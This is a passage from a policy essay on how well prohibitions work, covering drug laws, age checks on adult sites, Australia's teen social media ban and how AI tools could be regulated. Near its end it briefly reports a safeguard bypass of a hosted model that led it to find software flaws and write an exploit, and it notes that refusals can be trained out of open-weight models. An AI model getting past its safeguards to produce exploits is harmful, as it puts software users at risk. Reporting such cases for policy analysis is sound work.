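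Alcohol Prohibition fits this pattern. The economist Clark Warburton estimated in 1932 that Americans drank about 70 percent less beer in the late 1920s than before the First World War, but about 10 percent more spirits. Opioids offer some support as well. When US authorities restricted prescription painkillers, some dependent users switched to heroin and then to fentanyl. But the Inter-American Dialogue also reports that the restrictions had a delayed benefit, because fewer people started on prescription opioids.

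Keith Humphreys, an addiction researcher at Stanford, points out that wine and legal cannabis have become stronger too. Heroin had been illegal in the United States for about 90 years before fentanyl began to displace it in the 2010s, so prohibition alone can't explain the timing. When fentanyl grew scarce, dealers diluted it. Prohibition probably encourages smugglers to choose compact drugs, but new production methods and consumers' tastes also affect potency, so "iron law" overstates its effect.

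### When governments removed the penalties

Portugal decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2001. Police still confiscate the drugs and refer users to panels that can steer them towards treatment or impose minor penalties. Drug use didn't surge, and new HIV infections among people who inject drugs fell by more than 90 percent over the next two decades. Portugal also expanded treatment, so these results can't be credited to decriminalisation alone. Sporer and Glover, in *25 Years Of Drug Decriminalization In Portugal* (2026), emphasise building and sustaining a system that connects people with treatment, healthcare and social support.

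Oregon tried something similar with less preparation. Its voters passed Measure 110 in 2020, and from February 2021 people caught with small amounts of hard drugs faced a $100 fine instead of arrest. Treatment services didn't grow enough to meet the need. Overdose deaths rose from 816 in 2020 to 1,833 in 2023, according to the Salem Reporter, and the legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024. Deaths had already begun to fall by then. Police made 2,595 arrests with possession as the only charge in almost a year under the new law, Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported.

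Fentanyl makes these figures hard to interpret. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) found that fentanyl, which had spread across the United States from east to west, took hold in Oregon's drug supply in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. They compared Oregon with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the measure. Decriminalisation seemed to have increased deaths substantially, but the effect disappeared once they adjusted for fentanyl. The range of uncertainty was still wide, from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years.

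Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023 and 1,895 in neighbouring Washington, where a court struck down the possession law in February 2021. They also question how Zoorob and colleagues adjusted for the spread of fentanyl, which they had measured by its share of the drugs that police sent to laboratories. For example, police might send in 30 samples of fentanyl and 70 of other drugs. If they stop making possession arrests and send in the same 30 samples of fentanyl but only 35 of other drugs, fentanyl's share rises from 30 to 46 percent even though there is no more fentanyl than before. Adjusting for that share could therefore hide an effect of decriminalisation.

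According to City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, the economists found no similar rise in deaths in California, Nevada or Idaho, and they still found that decriminalization had a harmful effect when they used other measures of fentanyl's spread. The article treats these findings as nearly conclusive. Aaron Brown replies in Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026) that Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, which publishes City Journal, has overstated the evidence.

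Another study, *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA* (2026), places the turning point in Oregon's opioid deaths in December 2019, more than a year before decriminalisation, and finds no significant difference from neighbouring states afterwards. But those neighbours included Washington, as Webster notes when defending the result in *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"*. Washington had also removed criminal penalties for several months, so including it could hide an effect that the two states shared.

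None of these studies shows that decriminalisation saved lives. In British Columbia, which has ended a similar trial, police reports of possession fell by 39 percent while overdose deaths fell no faster than in Ontario or Alberta, according to *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026). Oregon's old possession law was preventing about 400 deaths a year if Hall and colleagues are right, even though police caught only a small fraction of drug use. If Zoorob and colleagues are right, the law did not measurably reduce deaths, and it gave thousands of people criminal records, with racial gaps in arrests.

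Decriminalising possession leaves supply illegal. Miron (2026), in *Decriminalization versus Legalization*, finds it plausible that decriminalisation increased overdoses, because it encourages demand while buyers still depend on a black market without quality control. Miron proposes legalising production and sale as well.

Cannabis is the main test of full legalisation. Colorado and Washington opened legal shops in 2014, Canada followed in 2018, and about half of US states now allow sales to adults. Prices fell and adult use rose. A 2022 study of twins by Stephanie Zellers and colleagues found that a twin living in a state where recreational cannabis was legal used it about 20 percent more often than a twin living where it was illegal. But use had been rising since the early 1990s, and much of the long-term growth came before legalisation. The ban had probably held consumption down somewhat,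 although Caulkins and Reuter note that the vast majority of people arrested for cannabis possession were never sentenced to jail.

### How far AI tools resemble drugs

| Feature | Illegal drugs | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Buyer and seller both want the sale | The user wants the output, though some uses have a victim who can complain |
| Place of use | Mostly private | Mostly private, but the provider of a hosted model can keep records |
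| Foreign supply | Smugglers have to cross a border | Users can reach a foreign service or download a foreign model |
| Another copy | Takes ingredients, labour and transport | Costs almost nothing once a developer has released the model |
| Demand | Dependent users buy most of the supply | Most users want to save time or improve their work |
| Suppliers | Many replaceable dealers | A few large companies run the leading hosted models |

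A downloadable AI model is harder to suppress than cocaine because it is so easy to copy. Seizing a third of a cocaine supply forces traffickers to buy and ship more, but deleting a third of a model's copies doesn't affect people who have the others. A model also has no shipment to intercept, and often no seller who must be paid for risking prison. Drug bans work mainly by raising prices, and enforcement can't do much to raise the price of a model. It can still make the model less convenient to find and use.

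Hosted models are much easier to control than drugs. A street dealer can take over a jailed rival's customers within days, but nobody can quickly replace a company that runs a leading model in its own data centres. The company also has assets to lose and, unlike a cocaine trafficker, a legal business to protect, so it usually has strong reasons to obey, as Anthropic did with the June order. But users can switch to a foreign provider without a smuggler's help.

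Demand for AI is probably easier to discourage as well. Caulkins and Reuter cite estimates that hard-core users account for 84 percent of US spending on cocaine and 93 percent of spending on heroin. Such users tolerate high prices and considerable danger. In Taggart Tech's debate, the speaker for a ban calls language models addictive, and some people do become attached to chatbots. But a student who can't use one to write an essay can still write the essay. Some workers have a stronger motive to use AI because they compete with people who use it.

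Some harms of drug prohibition would carry over to an AI ban more than others. A ban is unlikely to cause armed fights over street corners, and users are unlikely to steal to fund their use, since they can download models for free. The closest equivalent to poisoned liquor would be a model from an unreliable source that someone had altered to steal data or write unsafe code. Punishing individual users would cause harms similar to those of possession arrests, and would probably reach just as few users.

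Drug enforcement has done worst at shrinking established markets. A campus AI ban would also have to shrink an established market, because AI use is already common among students. A rule on a use of AI that few people have taken up would have better prospects.

### Whether a ban would push AI development underground

Some opponents of banning large AI developers expect a ban to backfire as drug bans did. Companies with huge data centres are easy to find, while small groups building on already released models are not. A ban on large data centres would also give developers a stronger reason to get more out of less hardware, much as smugglers look for more doses per gram. If the ban failed, governments might not know who was ahead or what methods they were using.

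Part of this is plausible. Governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and some researchers would probably continue in secret. But a small laboratory can make enormous quantities of fentanyl, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a skilled staff. Large developers also already try to use their hardware efficiently because it saves them money. A ban would increase the pressure on small groups to find efficient methods, but it would also stop much of the research they now learn from and the release of new models they could build on.

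Suppose large companies do 95 percent of the work on advanced AI and small groups do the other 5 percent. If a ban stopped the companies but led the small groups to double their output in secret, total work would still fall by 90 percent. That would be an improvement if the danger came mainly from the most capable systems, but not if it came from modest systems that nobody was watching. The improvement might also be temporary, because better methods could let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. The ban would then only have delayed those systems, while governments lost sight of much of the field.

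Work could also move to large companies in other countries. Taggart suspects that a national ban would move data centres abroad rather than prevent them, because some territory will always have looser laws. A data centre there is still easy to find, but the country that imposed the ban has no authority to close it.

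## What online age limits show

Online age limits resemble many AI rules more closely than drug laws do, because they usually apply to companies rather than users. A state that wants to keep children off pornography sites orders the sites to check ages. A child who gets past the check commits no offence, and neither does an adult who avoids it with a VPN.

Louisiana's age-verification law, in force since January 2023, became the template for laws in 24 other US states. Most of these laws cover sites on which at least a third of the material is pornographic. A site can check its visitors' ages itself or hire another company to do so. In Louisiana, private individuals can sue a site that fails to check, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

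Under this arrangement, officials can easily detect a site that ignores the law, because anyone can open it and see whether it asks for proof of age. Punishing the site is harder if its owner is abroad. Users face no penalty, so only the trouble of evading the check, or a sense that evading it is wrong, deters them.

### Where a hundred hours went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured how adults responded to the American laws. They used 2022–2024 browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had let the market research company Comscore track them. The laws took effect at different times, so the economists could compare each state where Pornhub had just blocked access with states where it had not. They followed both groups from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after, and treated the difference between their trends as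 the effect of the restrictions.

Pornhub, the largest adult site, blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly every state with an age-verification law. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether American states could sue foreign companies over these laws. Florida has since sued both sites.

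Among the 25 most popular adult sites, the time that people had spent before the restrictions divided roughly like this:

| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued at restricted sites through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

Total viewing therefore fell by 10 percent. But 50 of the 100 hours were on sites that didn't apply any restriction. Of the 50 hours on sites that did, 10 ended, a fall of 20 percent. The 10 percent figure measures the effect of the laws, and the 20 percent figure measures the effect of a block at the sites that impose it. Across all adult sites, including more than 200,000 small ones, viewing fell by 8 percent.

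Sites that ignored the law weakened online age limits more than VPNs did, though people often blame VPNs. If every large site had blocked access, and users everywhere had turned to VPNs as often as they did at the restricted sites, up to about 40 of the 100 hours would have ended. The number would probably have been lower, because some people who now switch sites would have used a VPN or found an obscure site instead. Suppose instead that states had made VPNs useless but left alone the sites that ignored the law. If the former VPN users had split evenly between switching sites and giving up, as the others did, 25 hours would have ended.

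These estimates describe adults, although the laws exist to protect children. Comscore has no data on minors' devices, and Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would evade the blocks easily. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without.

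The records also omit private browsing. A private window doesn't hide a user's location, so it doesn't get around a block, but people who use one may respond differently from people who don't. Computers made up 87 percent of the devices, while most visits to Pornhub come from phones. The economists had to infer VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites, and some of that time may have been spent reading the notice that the site was closed. They followed each state for only two months after its block. Still, in every group they examined, by age, sex, income and device, viewing fell by 15 percent or less.

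Data on Google searches show the same reactions but can't show their combined effect. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that had age-check laws with weighted combinations of states that didn't. Searches for Pornhub fell by about half, while searches for XVideos rose by nearly half and searches for VPNs by about a quarter. The first two changes can't be assumed to cancel out, because XVideos started from a smaller base and Google reports relative popularity instead of numbers of searches. Searches also don't measure VPN use, since someone who searches for a VPN once may use it every day for a year. And Google works out location from the internet address, so a Texan who looks for Pornhub through a VPN seems to be somewhere else. The Comscore data show a similar fall in time spent on Pornhub, 54 percent, but judging the laws by that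 site alone would greatly overestimate what they achieved.

### Britain, where more sites complied

Britain has required age checks on pornography since 25 July 2025, and its regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Pornhub introduced checks there instead of leaving at once. According to Ofcom, sites that checked ages received more than three-quarters of the daily traffic to the hundred most popular adult sites by the end of 2025.

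Ofcom's figures show that visits to adult sites fell by almost a third in the first three months of the UK's checks, a larger fall than in the United States. The number of daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Some of the new users evidently stopped, but daily use was still nearly 40 percent higher than before the checks.

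The larger British fall fits the idea that compliance by sites matters most, but the two countries' figures aren't directly comparable. Ofcom counted visits, while Brown and colleagues measured time. British visitors who use a VPN also appear to be abroad, so part of the fall in visits isn't real. The Comscore data avoid this problem because they record activity on the device itself. Ofcom's totals also combine adults and children, so an adult who avoids a pornography site because it asks for a passport lowers the count as much as a child who is kept out.

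### Australia's limit for under-16s

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The ban covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. They must take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from having accounts, even if a parent consents. Children and parents face no penalty.

The published results seem to conflict. In March 2026, Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that about seven in ten children who had accounts when the ban began were still on the restricted platforms, according to The Next Web's *Australia's child social media ban is failing*. The regulator's July survey found that the share of children with accounts had fallen from 52 to 42 percent, but that more than eight in ten still used social media. A June study in the British Medical Journal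 found that 85 percent of a group aged 12 to 17 still used restricted platforms, as ABC News reported in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). That age range includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the ban doesn't cover.

In the most detailed survey, *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues questioned 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April. Among those aged 14 and 15, 63.8 percent had used a platform covered by the ban in the past week, compared with 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, the ban had stopped about 27 percent of the users it was meant to stop.

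That estimate depends on the comparison group. Platform use rises with age among older Australian teenagers, so 87.1 percent may be too high a baseline. If the baseline were the 81 percent of 16-year-olds who use the platforms, adherence would be only 21 percent. Bursztyn and colleagues also compared against American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5 percent of whom used the platforms, which puts adherence at 35 percent. They checked for dishonest answers with randomized response, the method Elffers and colleagues used in the Netherlands, and got almost the same rate of use.

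Two months later, adherence had dropped to about 5 percent, according to a revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026). If older teenagers' use had not changed, about 83 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were using banned platforms, close to the regulator's figure of more than eight in ten.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
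| Regulator, March | Children who had accounts before the ban | Still on the platforms | About 7 in 10 |
| Regulator, July | Children under 16 | Having an account | 42%, down from 52% |
| Regulator, July | Children under 16 | Using social media | More than 8 in 10 |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, April | Ages 14 and 15 | Reduction in use, compared with older teenagers | About 25% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, two months later | Ages 14 and 15 | The same | About 5% |

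Much of the disagreement comes from confusing having an account with using a platform. The law forbids only having an account, so a child can still use social media by watching videos without logging in or by borrowing a parent's account. By July the share of children with accounts had fallen by about a fifth, which was some success by the law's wording. The law had achieved much less of its purpose, which was to protect children from what they meet on these platforms.

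Teenagers told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would leave the platforms only if about two-thirds of their peers left first, but they believed that about 30 percent had left. In the threshold models of Granovetter and Schelling, compliance keeps falling when the gap is that wide, and its later fall to 5 percent fits that prediction. Teenagers also thought those who complied were less popular. Among those who believed that most of their five closest friends were still on the platforms, about 81 percent were still on them too, compared with 37 percent of the rest, although this could partly be because similar teenagers become friends. The thresholds are teenagers' guesses about what they would do in a hypothetical situation. The paper discloses that Bursztyn runs a company that makes tools for limiting phone use and that Duckworth holds shares in it.

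Most of the evasion took little skill. Sixty-four percent of the 14- and 15-year-olds had never had an account removed, so they could carry on as before. The others mostly lied about their age or used a relative's account. Only 30 percent mentioned a VPN, and a quarter of those who ignored the ban said an adult or older sibling had helped them open a new account.

### Larger fines and lawsuits

In mid-2026, the government promised to double the original maximum fine for a platform from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and to give the regulator stronger powers to demand information (Albanese and Wells, *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). No platform had been fined at that point (The Nightly, *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban as maximum penalty doubled*). The Senate sent the bill to an eight-week inquiry in July, and a committee backed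 it in August, saying that higher penalties would provide "meaningful deterrence" (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). The maximum is now A$109.2 million (eSafety Commissioner, *Social media age restrictions*), which is more than the promised A$99 million because the law sets fines in penalty units and each unit is now worth more.

Doubling a fine that nobody has had to pay changes the expected penalty very little. If a platform puts its chance of the maximum fine at 1 percent, the increase from A$49.5 million to A$99 million raises its expected penalty by about A$500,000. The information powers may matter more, because they make a fine more likely. To win in court, the regulator has to show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and much of the evidence is in the company's own files. Nagin's conclusion that certainty deters more than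 severity may also apply to companies, although the research he reviewed concerned individuals.

On 20 October 2026, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was preparing a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reported that no case had yet been filed, and the government was still preparing one in early November. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts that it judged to belong to children. That number doesn't show how many of those children opened another account. According to other data, published in August, teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point.

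The ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, argues in an assessment that there is a limit to what stricter enforcement, through larger fines and better evidence, can achieve for this one measure. The independent MP Sophie Scamps argues in *Speaking to the strengthening enforcement for social media minimum age bill* that a child who gets in by posing as an adult is shown what adults are shown, and loses the safeguards a platform might give users it has identified as children. Evasion can therefore make the restricted activity more dangerous, as it did with bootleg alcohol.

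Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the act requires online services, including AI chatbots, to prevent foreseeable harm, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue. Such a duty can give some protection even to children who lie about their age, because a platform can make its recommendations safer for all its users without knowing how old they are.

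### The case for a leaky limit

The Australian government compares the ban to the drinking age. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has argued that although some people under 18 drink, nobody concludes that shops should sell them alcohol.

Research on drinking ages partly supports the comparison. The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found that Americans drink on about a fifth more days once they turn 21, the legal drinking age, and that their death rate rises by about 9 percent at the same birthday. Many Americans drink before 21, yet the limit still saves lives. But a shop assistant can refuse to sell alcohol to a teenager, and can lose a job for selling it. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, a teenager can open a social media platform on any device at any hour.

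Friction may also work better on younger children. A ten-year-old is less likely than a fifteen-year-old to know what a VPN is, and many ten-year-olds have no account to give up. The survey evidence for this is weak. In the spring of 2026, 57 percent of Australian 14-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 68 percent of 15-year-olds. That gap is wider than the yearly increase among older teenagers, but the survey covered only about 230 people of these two ages, so the difference could be due to chance.

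The argument about younger children is stronger for future groups of children. The teenagers who said that two-thirds of their peers would have to leave already had friends on the platforms. A child who turns 12 in 2028 might have few classmates who ever joined, and so would give up little by staying off. Caulkins and Reuter's view that enforcement works better before a drug becomes popular suggests the same. Nobody can test this yet, and it depends on the platforms keeping new children out.

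Defenders also say that enforcement is unfinished. Stephen Lloyd, representing the government, told the High Court that it was unclear whether non-compliance came from weak age-checking technology or from platforms' failure to use it, according to Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). Fines could fix the problem if platforms have good tools and haven't used them, but would push platforms towards demanding documents if the tools can't tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old. Sixty-four percent of the younger teenagers still had their old accounts, which suggests that the platforms had not yet seriously tested how determined teenagers are to get back in.

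This defence needs a limit, because any failed rule can be excused by saying that enforcement has not really begun. A fair test would be whether use among children falls after a court has fined a large platform, or after the platforms have removed most of the old accounts. If neither reduces use, the critics will have been right about more than the early months.

### How much effectiveness a court requires

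In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, argued that the law burdened adults' right to see legal material and left children many other sources of pornography, including search engines and social media.

The result depended mainly on how closely the Court would examine the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, a state must show that it has chosen the least restrictive means of reaching a compelling goal. The Court reasoned that Texas may keep this material from children, that a power to set an age limit includes a power to check ages, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied the more lenient *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law must serve an important interest that the state would achieve less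 effectively without it, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The law doesn't have to work well, or better than the alternatives. Texas could start with the sites that specialise in pornography and leave the rest for later.

An earlier case shows how much the choice of standard matters. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law that threatened commercial websites with penalties unless they kept such material from children, and it left in place an order blocking the law. It did so partly because filtering software on a family's computer might work better, since a filter also blocks foreign sites that American law can't reach. The Court therefore treated sites that ignore the law as a reason to doubt it in 2004, but the same problem didn't win the industry its case in 2025. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, would have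 required Texas to show that it couldn't protect children as well while burdening adults less.

A fall of 10 percent would probably be enough to satisfy the majority's test if it held for children too. But the ruling settles only whether a state may pass such a law. A legislator can accept the ruling and still think a 10 percent fall doesn't justify the law's burdens.

Effectiveness plays a larger part in the Australian challenge, which the High Court heard on 3 and 4 November 2026. Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, argue that the ban violates the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill thought out" and a "profound restriction on political debate", as AsiaOne reported in *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit also argued that the restriction on young people's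 speech was out of proportion to the benefit of keeping them off social media. Lloyd replied that the burden was "indirect and modest in extent", since children can still see some content without an account, and that the law would help protect them despite the non-compliance. The judges have not yet ruled.

A ban that keeps few children off social media brings little benefit, but it also silences few children. But adults may have to prove their age no matter how many children evade the ban, so evasion reduces the public benefit of the checks without reducing the burden on adults.

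### The price of a check that is harder to evade

A platform can't find the children among its users without checking the adults too. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, 500 of them under 16, and uses software that guesses ages from faces and behaviour. If the software flags 90 percent of the children and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, 450 children and 475 people who are old enough will have to prove their age. Adjusting the software to flag more children will usually flag more of the older users as well. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever children are a small share of users.

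Proving one's age creates a record that someone can steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to contest a decision about their age. A similar leak from a pornography site could also reveal what someone watches.

Under Australia's law, platforms can't force anyone to use government identification, must offer reasonable alternatives, and must destroy the information they collect after using it, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age and age assurance trial fact sheet*. These protections also make the age limit easier to evade. A platform that can't insist on a document has to rely more on face estimates, which are least reliable for people close to the age limit. It also can't easily recheck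 a doubtful case once it has destroyed the information.

Enforcement against the platforms raises its own privacy concerns. According to So, the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the stronger information powers but asked for clear limits, warning that the regulator could use the powers to demand documents from parents and children. A law that avoids punishing families could still lead officials to examine their messages and records.

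The weight given to such burdens is partly a question of principle. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Australien*, an article for a Swedish internet-freedom campaign, that the Northern Territory's government told the High Court that people should not assume they can participate in politics without losing any privacy. Alexandersson objects that dissidents and people who fear the authorities need anonymity to speak at all. A quick face scan is a nuisance for most adults, but an average over all users hides the few for whom a record linking their name to their account could be dangerous.

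Moving the check to the device might reduce evasion and the number of records. A phone would verify its owner's age once, at setup, and then send each site only a signal showing whether the user is old enough. A VPN would no longer help, because the check wouldn't depend on the phone's apparent location. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, supports this approach, and Meta wants a single age signal from the operating system or app store. Both companies would benefit, since Apple and Google would have to do most of the checking.

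Brown and colleagues point out that a device check would not stop people from moving to sites that don't comply with the law, because those sites would have no reason to request the user's age status from the phone. A teenager could also borrow an adult's phone. To close those gaps, a government would have to block foreign sites or require phones to block them, which would mean every adult's device had to enforce a list of forbidden sites.

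## Which AI rules governments can enforce, and against whom

A government that wants to restrict an AI tool can usually find a company to give orders to. It can act against the developer that trains the model, the service that runs it, the firms that distribute it or handle its payments, or the websites where people post what it produces. It can also act against users, but this is harder because there are millions of them and they mostly use AI in private.

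| Target | What officials can detect | Whom they can fine | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public releases and very large data centres | The company, if it has sales or assets within reach | Use a model from another country |
| Hosted service | Whether it is available, and how it answers test questions | The provider | Use a VPN, lie about their age or switch services |
| App store, payment firm or web host | Whether it serves a banned tool | A few large companies | Go straight to a website or pay in cryptocurrency |
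| Site where people share outputs | Public posts and victims' complaints | The site's operator | Post elsewhere or send private messages |
| User | Little, unless an output leads to a complaint | The individual | Keep the use private |

Officials can test many of these companies from outside. An investigator can open a chatbot account as a 13-year-old, search an app store for a banned tool, or report an image and see whether the site removes it. These tests don't reveal what a particular user asked for, but the provider of a hosted model has that information because every request passes through its computers. Anthropic, for example, kept customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to find attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

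A state could order providers to search these records and report users, but users would lose considerable privacy. In *Government Has a Choice*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues that prompts are more like search queries and private messages than public posts, and that a duty to monitor them would quickly lead to widespread corporate surveillance. He would rather regulate what chatbots produce, such as their answers to someone who mentions self-harm. Regulators can test those answers without reading anyone's conversations.

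The European Union regulates the developers of general-purpose models directly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep selling in Europe, but much less of one to a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no European business.

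### Open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer monitor, change or switch off that copy. The user can train it further to remove the refusals the developer built in. If the developer later releases a safer version, the old copies still work.

Governments can still regulate the release of a model, or order the sites that distribute it to take it down. Hardware also limits private use. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while a typical laptop has 16. Most people who use the largest open-weight models therefore rely on a company to run them, and a government can regulate that company like any other provider of hosted services if the company is within its jurisdiction. The models that people run on their own laptops are smaller and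 weaker.

The best open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones. In June 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Its V4 model performed about as well as models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released that February and March.

If that gap persists, restricting a new ability in hosted models will keep it from determined users for only a few months. Even a short delay can be valuable. If hosted models become able to find a new kind of software flaw, companies have time to fix their products before open-weight models catch up.

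### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy was an early test of how people respond when they lose access to a hosted model. Its data protection authority found no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train ChatGPT, and the chatbot became unavailable there on 1 April 2023.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the sudden announcement to measure the effect on programmers. It compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Releases are rare, so this was a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. The study's other measures of output did not change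 significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. Less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had trouble spotting its mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block. The early figure of 50 percent is therefore a poor guide to the block's effect on productivity.

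Some Italians clearly looked for ways round the block. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week, on a scale where 100 is the peak. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not get daily data on VPN use, so they also looked at Tor, a network that hides people's locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. Italian use of Tor's unlisted entry points rose by about 9 percent that week, while use of its ordinary ones hardly changed. Nobody knows what share of ChatGPT's Italian users kept using it. Programmers had less reason to evade the block than other people, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available.

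Users could easily evade the block with VPNs, but it still changed what OpenAI did. Within a month, the company had responded to the authority's concerns with measures such as a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data and an age check for Italian users. The authority then let ChatGPT return. The block put effective pressure on OpenAI because the company wanted its Italian users back.

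### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic applied the same kind of pressure to much stronger models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards. With it, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic received the order on the evening of 12 June, and it took effect immediately.

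On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after going offline.

A government can thus get a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in hours, or get it changed, without touching any user's computer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Every Fable user got the filter when the model returned, which would have been impossible if they had been running downloaded copies.

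The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it also shut out Americans because Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, calls the order "tantamount to a blanket ban" and thinks it would have been nearly impossible to apply the distinction quickly to such a widely used product. Anthropic could have complied more precisely if it had held proof of every user's nationality, but collecting that proof would create the same privacy problems as collecting proof of age.

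It is less clear whether the order kept anything dangerous out of foreign hands. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, foreigners could already get everything in Amazon's report from other models. They may not have been able to get everything Mythos offers, since Anthropic itself describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

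Many users moved to Chinese models that month. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets more than 8 million users switch between models. In the last week of June, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 25 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, more than twice as many as at the end of May. American models processed about 14 trillion that week.

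The order explains only part of this. Some Chinese models cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase switched much of its work to them to save money. Gordon reports that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order. OpenRouter's customers are mainly engineers who pay for a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switched more readily than most people would.

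Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing that the government should have issued it. It accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order was about as enforceable as a rule can be, but its enforceability didn't address that complaint.

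### Age limits for chatbots

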